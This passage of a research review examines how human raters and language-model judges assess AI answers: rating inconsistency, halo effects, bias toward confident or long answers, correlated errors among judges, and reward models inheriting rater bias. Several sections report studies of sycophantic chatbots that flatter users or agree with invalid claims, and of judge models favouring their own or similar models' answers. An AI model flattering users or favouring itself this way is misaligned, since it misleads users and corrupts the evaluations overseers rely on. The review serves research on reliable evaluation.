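All these comparisons assume that a rater has a settled view of an answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), tests that assumption in two data sets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once, and counted their ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

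About 20% of the 683 pairs in PRISM were inconsistent, as were 36% of the 673 pairs in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. Both PRISM figures can be correct only if the raters with high rates contributed few pairs, or if the median leaves out some of the consistent raters. The overall 20% is safer to use.

Some people gave very different ratings to the same or similar text. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request in different words. The first case shows why agreement between ratings given in the same sitting can mislead. If the person had also rated the reply for clarity and friendliness each time, those scores might have risen and fallen with the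 overall rating, producing a high correlation even though none of the scores reflected a lasting opinion.

The researchers then tested whether unstable ratings affect the final labels. For 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, removing the more inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency didn't cancel out.

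The 18.6% should be compared with the result of removing the same number of raters at random, since removing any large group would change the verdict on some closely divided prompts. The link between consistency and high harm ratings may also partly result from the scale itself, because someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way would produce better reward models.

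NVIDIA removed people who disagreed with other raters, which could remove the only person who checked a fact. Ghafouri and colleagues instead removed people whose own ratings were inconsistent, so someone with an unusual but steady view would stay. But a rater who always misreads "helpful" as "informative" will also pass every repeat test. To find such cases, they recommend other methods, including interviews about how raters understand the criteria.

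## Experiments that separate the raters or alter the answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, separated the raters as groups A and B do. They used 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Another group, which nobody from the first could join, rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Four people in each group judged each text.

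### Which errors lowered the overall rating

The researchers used a lasso regression to predict a text's overall rating from the errors the other group marked. Each weight estimates how many points an error takes off the rating. Refusals lowered the rating most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misreporting something in the user's request) lowered it much less.

Four of the ten error types got zero weight. Lasso shrinks weights towards zero, and does so most strongly for rare errors, so the zeros don't prove that raters ignore harmful content or bad grammar, which hardly ever occurred. But this shrinkage can't explain why refusals outranked factual errors, because crowdworkers marked only about 2% of texts as refusals and about 6% as factually wrong.

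The weight for factual errors may be small because the people who gave overall ratings didn't mind the errors, or because they didn't notice them. A refusal is obvious at a glance, while checking a fact takes a search. Even the people looking for errors agreed least about facts, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. Their instructions told them to look up facts online, but they earned £0.60 per pair of texts and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

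### Answers shown with the wrong prompt

In the study's discriminant check, crowdworkers saw some answers paired with the wrong prompt, next to a correctly matched answer from the same model. They correctly marked the mismatched answers as less relevant, and their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting hardly changed. But they also marked these answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though a wrong prompt can't make a statement false and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request.

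Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a bad first impression and then found more faults. Raters scored the misplaced answer below its neighbour more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them had the same bad impression. Splitting the raters doesn't remove this kind of halo effect, because the whole pool shares the bias. It lowers criterion scores and overall ratings together, or raises both if the impression is good.

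### Confident and cautious answers

In a second study, the researchers changed the tone of the answers. They had five language models write 1,500 texts, some with no special instructions and others with hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Separate groups again marked errors and gave overall ratings, and a third group rated how assertive and complex each text was. The three researchers also checked 300 texts for each kind of error.

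| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex, technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

These figures leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24%. Of the three tones, crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative texts and the most in the cautious texts, the reverse of what the researchers found.

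Some of the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers comes from taking the majority vote on each text, which drops any error that only one rater in four noticed. But the same rule applied to every tone, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap was 22 percentage points for authoritative texts and only 5 for cautious ones.

The researchers' percentages come from small samples, about 50 to 60 texts for each instruction. The 24.6% is probably 14 texts out of 57, and the 12.5% is probably 6 out of 48, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two gaps is less likely to be due to chance. Besides differing in tone, the cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why crowdworkers reported more. A cleaner experiment would use texts that state the same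 facts in two tones.

#### Why separate groups weren't enough

Separating the groups removed rater-specific bias from the comparison, but both groups read the same confident prose. If the confident tone leads one group to miss errors and the other to give higher ratings, the two sets of scores agree for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

The evidence that confidence raises overall ratings is a correlation of 0.68 between one group's ratings of assertiveness and another group's ratings of quality. This doesn't prove that assertiveness caused the high ratings, because good answers may sound more assured. The hidden instructions also produced an unusually wide range of tones, which tends to raise a correlation. Raters seem to have punished caution more than they rewarded confidence, since on average cautious texts scored worst, while authoritative ones scored only slightly higher than texts written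 without instructions.

Assertiveness therefore probably raises both overall ratings and scores for correctness. Complex language correlated at 0.53 with overall quality, but crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex texts as in simple ones. Complexity did seem to hide repetition, which the researchers found in 15.2% of the complex texts and crowdworkers in only 3.2%.

The researchers' own checks are the closest thing to an outside standard in this study. But the researchers knew the hypothesis and could see the tone of every text, so they may have searched the confident texts harder for errors. Confident prose may also have misled them, in which case the crowd missed even more errors than the table suggests. They acknowledged that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased and put "expert" in quotation marks. Planting known false statements in the texts would have given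 a firmer standard.

The people who marked errors in the study also gave an overall rating at the end. For almost every kind of error, their marks correlated more strongly with their own overall ratings than with the separate group's. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, since a list of errors leads raters to count those errors in their overall rating. Biases specific to each rater would also produce this difference.

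### Rating criteria together or one at a time

Raters usually score an answer on all the criteria at once, so halo can spread from one score to the next. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, measured this effect with 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles for job applications. Workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site scored the texts from 1 to 5 for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In one condition, workers scored all five criteria at once. In the other, each task covered a single criterion, and the researchers released the tasks for different criteria on different days.

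| | One at a time | All together |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, reviews | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Average score, profiles | 3.43 | 3.45 |
| Variance across criteria, reviews | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Variance across criteria, profiles | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The variance here measures how much one worker's scores for the same text differed across criteria. Joint rating reduced it by more than a third for reviews and by more than a quarter for profiles, but hardly changed the average scores. Because one of the five criteria was overall quality, joint rating would tend to bring the other scores closer to the overall rating, which is the agreement that developers measure.

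Halo may not account for the whole effect. When workers score the criteria on different days, their mood and attention vary between scores, which adds to the variance. Many people also took part in both conditions (137 for the reviews and 262 for the profiles). Ito and Kashima say in one place that the joint tasks came last and in another that they came first, so it's hard to judge whether practice affected the results.

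#### A correction for the rater's impression

Ito and Kashima also tried to remove the effect statistically. Their basic model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = text's quality + adjustment for the criterion + worker's leniency + noise

The adjustment covers both the text's particular strength on that criterion and the tendency of scores on that criterion to run high or low. The improved model adds the worker's impression of the text, which is the same for all five criteria:

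impression = text's quality + worker's leniency + random departure

rating = impression + adjustment for the criterion + noise

The random departure represents the halo effect. If a worker gives a dull review five high scores, the basic model treats them as five separate pieces of evidence that the review is good. The improved model can attribute all five to one favourable impression. A further change gives every criterion the same amount of noise.

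The researchers tested the models on joint ratings from five to ten workers. They compared the estimates with the average of 100 ratings given one criterion at a time, which they treated as the truth. With ten workers and both changes, the rank correlation for a text's general quality rose from 0.31 to 0.60 for reviews and from 0.74 to 0.82 for profiles. But with six workers, the correlation for profiles fell from 0.73 to 0.67, and with ten, the correlation for the profiles' "overall" scores fell from 0.58 to 0.38.

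The correction seems useful for general quality but unreliable for separate criteria. Neither it, the Rasch correction, nor averaging 100 separate ratings can remove an impression that all the workers share.

### When the recorded choice is secretly swapped

People may also adjust their reasons to fit a verdict they believe they have given. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one's own choice has been changed. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for it in 50 people, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. After half of their choices, participants saw a new page that showed the chosen answer and asked them to justify choosing it. On four of these pages, the experiment secretly showed the rejected answer instead, labeled as their choice.

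Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that mentioned Venus. When the page instead showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

That example is not typical, since only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped answer. Another 34.5% fitted the answer the person had actually chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Many participants therefore seem to have remembered something about their original choice even when they didn't object to the swap.

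The low rate of objections also has ordinary explanations. The page displayed only one answer, so participants had to remember two unfamiliar texts to notice the swap. Some may have noticed and said nothing. Wu classed 40% of participants as showing some awareness, including nine who never objected during the task but described the swap afterwards. Language models did most of the coding, although Wu checked which answer each justification drew on.

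The experiment is a good reason not to treat a recorded preference as a settled view that the rater could later recognise and defend. It also makes raters' written reasons weak evidence of what caused their choices. It doesn't prove that the original choices were random, and testing that requires repeat ratings like those Ghafouri and colleagues examined. If raters give an overall verdict before scoring the criteria, some may choose criterion scores that justify the verdict. This would raise the agreement between the two measures without necessarily raising the average of either.

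### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people prefer sycophantic answers, using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and the researchers used its labels to predict which answer people had preferred. With the other features held equal, each feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. In a separate test, people tended to prefer correct answers to well-written ones that confirmed a user's mistake, though not reliably.

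In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sorted users' claims by whether they were valid, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. They examined preferences from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (where users vote on answers from different models) and Community Alignment (which has raters in five countries). A language model graded how agreeable each answer was. The table gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

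| Claims in the prompt | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Raters preferred agreeable answers only weakly overall, and much of that preference occurred where agreement was appropriate. The clearest sign that raters like flattery is the strong preference in Chatbot Arena for answers that agree with invalid claims. Raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answers to such claims, so the bias may be limited to particular groups of raters and rating tasks. But the prompts and answers also differed between the data sets, and agreeable answers may have been better in other ways that the grading missed.

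#### Experiments with more and less agreeable answers

Randomly assigning people flattering or critical answers gives better evidence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 804 people read about a personal conflict and imagine being the author, whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant then read either an answer that took the author's side or a similarly written one that didn't. Those who read the supportive answer rated its quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, and participants rated the supportive version 0.46 points higher.

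Participants also rated the supportive chatbot 6% to 9% higher on trust scales with items such as "truthful", "capable" and "dependable". These items describe the chatbot as a whole, but scoring rules for single answers use similar words, so flattery would probably raise criterion scores as well as overall ratings.

The second experiment may exaggerate the appeal of flattery because the critical chatbot it used for comparison had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is far from neutral advice.

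Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a gentler critic. They had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. On five-point scales, participants rated it 0.78 points lower than the unmodified model for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Yet in a separate test, where a user kept pressing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version finished with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the unmodified model. Participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its disagreement, since the study didn't vary the two separately.

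Two other versions had instructions to be more flattering, but their ratings were no better than the unmodified model's. The unmodified model already matched users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on tests where 50% would be neutral.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides stronger contrary evidence. In the study, 1,500 people did tasks such as investing money or forecasting share prices, some with advice from a chatbot. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning. For a more sycophantic version, the gap was 59 points, and participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable.

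These results are consistent with each other if people like some validation but not too much. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) found that trust and perceived competence rose and then fell as validation increased. A developer who tests only neutral and mildly flattering answers could therefore find a bias toward flattery that would not appear in a comparison of mild and heavy flattery.

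What raters are asked to judge also matters. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Raters may therefore reward flattery more when they judge whether a response "shows understanding" than when they judge whether its advice is useful.

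In most of these experiments, people rated answers addressed to them or to someone they imagined being. Flattery may have less effect on a professional rater who reads a stranger's conversation.

### Length and formatting

The evidence on length is weaker because longer answers usually differ in other ways too. In Hosking and colleagues' first study, overall ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in both short and long answers, so length seems to raise overall ratings without a matching rise in correctness scores. But preferring longer answers could be good judgement, since they may contain more of what the user needs.

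*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reward models gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text didn't make them more helpful. The models may have learned this from raters, but a reward model that favours long answers doesn't prove that its raters did. In another experiment, Wu trained a reward model after randomly swapping half of the preference labels in HH-RLHF, so that the labels carried no information about what people preferred. The model's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length.

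Raters may also favour formatting because developers tell them to. In its guidelines for the HelpSteer2 preferences, NVIDIA told raters to prefer better formatting when the prompt didn't ask for a particular format. It ranked formatting below correctness but above clarity. It also told raters to penalise needless length and to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers. The raters' preference for formatting in these data therefore comes partly from their instructions. Good formatting would raise overall preferences more directly than criterion scores, since none of the five criteria was formatting, although it could also make an answer seem more coherent.

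To properly measure raters' bias toward length or formatting, researchers would need to show them the same content with and without padding, or with and without headings and lists.

### Trained raters who seldom mention style

A study of NVIDIA's raters also suggests that training can keep raters focused on substance. Wang and colleagues asked the raters to explain their preferences and had a language model classify 6,618 of the explanations. About 61% discussed correctness and 24% length. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic features such as friendliness, humour or authority, and 1.4% mentioned a match with the user's views or style. Wang and colleagues credit their guidelines, which told raters to look up facts they were unsure about and to prefer answers that challenged a false premise or admitted uncertainty when a question had no definite answer.

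Such instructions may well make raters less swayed by confidence and flattery. But raters can't mention an influence in their explanations if they didn't notice it. A rater who misses a mistake because the answer sounds confident will sincerely say that the answer was accurate. Raters also knew which reasons the guidelines approved of, and may have cited those more readily.

In the same data, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that raters may have favoured whichever answer they read last. If the order did affect raters, few would have noticed it or given it as a reason.

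## Language models as raters

A model judge can check an answer against the criteria, give the overall rating, or do both, and it costs much less than human raters. Agreement between a model judge and people is weaker evidence of quality when they tend to make the same mistakes. Many model judges were trained on human ratings, so they may repeat people's mistakes. They also have their own severity and halo effects, and they often make the same mistakes as each other.

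### An audit of twelve judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested model judges with methods that education researchers developed for human markers. Twelve models from four providers marked 2,377 school essays over 110,571 calls. Of the essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, with marks for five competencies that add up to a total out of 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays that two trained people had already marked. Each judge marked each essay at least three times, except for one model that became unavailable before it could mark the English essays. Sunkavalli fixed in advance the hypotheses and most of the rules for testing them.

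On the Portuguese essays, the judges' totals correlated with the human totals at 0.47 to 0.56, so a developer choosing a judge by correlation would see little difference between them. But the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest averaged 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. On the English essays, the two trained markers' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages covered 15% to 33% of it. The range tends to be wider for eleven judges than for two people, but the standard deviation of the judges' severity was still 8 to 15 times that of the markers.

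Sunkavalli found no evidence that correcting for these differences in severity changed which judges agreed best with people, though the test could have detected only large changes. But severity had large effects when the pass mark was fixed. With a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all essays passed on the human marks but failed with one harsh judge. Adjusting that judge's marks using 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% then passed with the judge after failing on the human marks.

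Severity also depended on whether a judge used criteria. When the judges gave the same essays one overall mark instead of five competency marks, their severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks. A model's criterion total and its overall rating can therefore differ considerably in severity. Severity also changed between model versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average mark was 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

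Repeating the calls made the marks more consistent but not more accurate. Reliability, meaning how well a judge would reproduce its own marks, reached 0.80 with a single call for nine judges and with two calls for the other three. Sunkavalli compared the judges' typical error with the typical difference between the two trained markers. On three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge's error was larger than the difference between the markers (0.85 points against 0.63 on one set, for example). On the fourth, it was slightly smaller.

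The judges also agreed with each other more than with people. The audit's variance figures imply that two judges' average marks for the Portuguese essays would correlate at about 0.77. Noise in the human marks could explain the whole gap only if their reliability were about 0.35. That is low compared with the English essays, whose trained markers correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77. But the Portuguese marks could be very noisy, because they came from online correction services and the collection doesn't record who gave them.

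### Measuring halo in a model judge

Sunkavalli measured halo with the many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each mark from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. A residual is the difference between the actual mark and the prediction. If a judge gives an essay more than the predicted mark for grammar, argument and the other competencies, the residuals rise together. Halo is measured as the average correlation among these residuals.

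The judges' average halo was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli compared this with human marks for several traits on two sets of English essays. The human figures were 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, with a pooled value of 0.15. The judges seemed to show more halo than people, but the difference exceeded the margin fixed in advance by only 0.016. The languages and criteria also differed, since the judges marked Portuguese essays and the people marked English ones.

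Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same traits on the same English essays, and fitted a single Rasch model to the scores from both the people and the judges.

| English essay set | Halo, model judges | Halo, the two human markers |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge now showed more halo than the more halo-prone person. The people's halo figures had risen sharply, although their marks hadn't changed. This is probably because the Rasch model estimates an essay's quality from everyone's marks, and the judges far outnumbered the people. If a person rated an essay above the judges' consensus on every trait, that person's residuals would rise together, and the measure would count this as halo even if the person was right. Sunkavalli leaves open whether judges or people show more halo.

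In the audit, six low-cost judges marked 125 Portuguese essays again, using a separate call for each competency. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed less halo. Some evaluators already score each criterion separately for this reason, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main runs.

Reducing halo doesn't guarantee more accurate verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve judges in several languages, comparing separate calls for each criterion with a joint call for all of them. It measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives each possible verdict equal weight. Separate calls lowered macro-F1 by 3.0 points when the judges had to explain their verdicts and by 0.2 points when they didn't. Developers who separate the criteria should check accuracy as well as halo.

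### How earlier scores pull later ones

Part of the halo effect probably arises because language models generate text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If a judge writes an 8 for coherence, that 8 becomes part of the input for its accuracy score.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries on four criteria in one output. Its scores for coherence and for consistency with the article correlated at 0.979, while human experts' scores correlated at 0.315. The gap somewhat overstates the problem, because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, which tends to lower their correlation. GPT-4's high correlation could also come from a general impression that affected all four scores, even if the first score had no influence on the others.

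In a second test on GPT-3.5, Stureborg and colleagues examined order more directly by moving coherence from first place in the output to second, third and fourth. The rank correlation between the model's coherence scores and the experts' went from 0.400 to 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368. The decline is small and uneven, but it is what we'd expect if later scores pick up errors from earlier ones.

Later work confirms that order matters. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that scores change with the order of the criteria, and that models favour score options in certain positions on the list. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models answer ten questions about online comments, then reversed the order of the questions. The reversal made the four least capable models significantly less likely to report hatefulness. For the most affected model, the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer fell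 by nearly half. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) used a stricter design, in which the prompt included a randomly chosen low score presented as an earlier evaluation. The paper concludes that such scores compromise the independence of the new judgement.

If a judge model scores the criteria and then gives an overall mark in the same output, its tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written will by itself make the two agree. Separate calls remove this effect, but both scores still come from the same model, so any lasting preference, such as one for long answers, will affect both.

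### Where models and people disagree

Sachdeva and Boudol's data include both criterion scores and something close to an overall rating. Nine of the ten questions are about particular features of a comment, such as whether it dehumanises people or calls for violence, and the tenth is whether the comment is hate speech. All nine models reported hatefulness more readily than the median person. Every model was especially ready to apply the overall label, but they were generally less ready than expected to report dehumanisation, violence or calls for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the severe questions more literally than people do and apply the overall label more broadly.

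Weights that reproduce people's overall ratings might therefore not reproduce a model's. Even so, a scale built only from the models' answers ranked the comments in almost the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The models' thresholds varied with the group that a comment attacked. For example, all nine models reported hatefulness more readily when a comment targeted Muslims. Since the scale comes from human ratings, this difference could reflect bias in either the models or the people.

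Cong and colleagues asked whether models and people find the same answers hard to judge. They used 17 fairly small models and 1,600 news summaries, rated on four criteria. They fitted a separate Rasch model to each group's ratings and counted a case as hard when its ratings were far from those the Rasch model predicted. The two groups' estimates of a summary's quality correlated at 0.37, but their measures of hardness correlated at only 0.145. Models had the most trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with the article, with 75% of cases hard for them and 51% for people. People had more trouble judging coherence, with 57% of cases hard for them and 35% for models.

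This suggests that the two groups make errors on different cases, which would make a model useful as a second measure. But each human hardness score comes from only eight ratings, and the resulting noise would lower the correlation even if the same cases were hard for both groups. Cong and colleagues also measured the size of the departures but not their direction. A false sentence that fooled nearly every person and model would look easy because their ratings would agree.

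Developers' choices between pieces of code show that models and people differ in what they value. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) had 13 model judges predict which of two code completions, edits or chat answers a developer had preferred. The best judges beat guessing by 6 to 18 percentage points, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the two suggestions swapped places. People also disagreed with each other. On 30 examples of each kind, the majority of a separate group agreed with the original developer 67% to 83% of the time.

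To explain the gap, Mittal and colleagues had a language model compare each pair on a list of criteria, then estimated the weights that would best reproduce the choices of the developers and of each judge. Eight criteria had significantly different weights. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations of the code, while developers preferred shorter ones. In completions, judges gave more weight to the code's logic and less to its clarity than developers did. The judges may be right in some of these disagreements, since a developer who picks a suggestion quickly may not notice that it doesn't work.

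### Errors that models share

Using several judges instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably exceed these chance figures. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, and tempting options don't obviously explain that.

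Shared errors distort a judge's marks in a predictable way. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, marking other models' answers against its own. When a weaker model made the same mistake as the judge, its answer was marked correct, which inflated its score. Stronger models lost marks on questions they answered correctly but the judge got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The simplest version of the measure is

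similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

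Judges may also favour their own answers. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine judges' ratings of 5,364 answers with ratings by trained people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than answers that people had rated equally good, and also favoured answers from models in the same family. One small Llama model rated its own answers lower. Because the human ratings were noisy, the method can't fully remove real differences in quality, and some apparent favouritism may reflect differences that the people missed.

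#### Why nine judges can count as two

Suppose nine judges each decide whether an answer is correct, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. Now suppose one answer in ten contains a confident falsehood that fools every judge. On the rest, each judge errs independently one time in nine, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority is then right only 90% of the time, and adding judges can't raise that figure, because the falsehoods would fool them too.

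The errors of any two judges in the second case correlate at 0.44. The effective number of judges is therefore 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2, by the formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk used for human workforces. Unanimity also becomes misleading, because judges with the shared weakness are unanimous on 41% of answers and wrong on about a quarter of those. If their errors were independent, all nine would almost never be wrong together.

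Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found almost the same number in real judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so they counted as 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single judge, while independent errors would have given about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Changing the prompt barely affected the effective number of judges, and having the models reason step by step lowered it slightly.

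Kohli also estimated that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, which suggests that people are more varied than the models. But the comparison is unfair to the models because the study treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, which hides errors that most people share and exposes errors that all the models share.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on 400 answer pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels the better answer in each pair.

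| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest models came from different companies, yet they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Their effective number, which measures how much separate evidence the votes contain, was less than two judges, but they were still the most accurate panel. A few excellent judges with similar errors can outperform a varied panel of poor ones. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the panel of eleven did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three strongest.

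Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that treated every judge's vote as a separate observation with one that treated each pair of answers as a single observation. In up to 28% of comparisons, only the first test found a significant difference.

### How a judge inherits its raters' biases

Many language model judges are trained on people's preferences. A reward model trained on thousands of choices learns what the raters have in common, including their shared biases. If most raters prefer confident answers, the model has to score confident answers higher to predict their choices well. It can't learn the noise in the data, and it learns little about individual tastes if each rater contributes only a few choices.

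In the variance model, quality accounts for 0.4 of the variance in a human rating and pool-wide bias accounts for 0.2. Suppose training works perfectly, so that the reward model's score consists only of quality and pool-wide bias.

| Source of the score | Correlation with one rater | Correlation with the outside standard |
|---|---|---|
| A second rater | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A reward model that learns all that the raters share | 0.77 | 0.52 |
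| A judge that measures only quality | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The trained model agrees with a rater more closely than another person or a perfect judge of quality does, so a developer who chose a judge by agreement alone would pick the trained model over the perfect judge. The trained model still judges quality better than a single person does, because it has averaged out individual quirks. But its high agreement comes partly from the bias it learned.

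Evidence that this happens in practice is mostly indirect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built predictors that used only the surface form of two answers. These matched 67% of human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons, where random guessing would match about half. A reward model trained on such votes could therefore match many of them without assessing the content. But surface form may predict votes partly because better answers tend to be longer or better organised, so the 67% isn't a measure of bias.

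A reward model can also acquire a bias that doesn't come from its raters, as Wu's experiment with randomly swapped labels showed. To show directly that a model inherits bias from its raters, researchers could train separate copies on ratings from two groups that differ in a known bias, and see whether the copies differ in the same way.

Developers can pass on raters' bias without training a model if they choose among ready-made judges by their agreement with people. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer from a Thai law exam that three examiners marked 1, 7 and 8. The marking rules didn't settle the point they disagreed on, and three model judges gave between 5.5 and 6. The examiners' average is closer to the two high marks, so a judge that marked like the strict examiner would agree less with the average and be rejected. If the strict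 examiner was right, developers would be rejecting the best judge.

### What a model can still add

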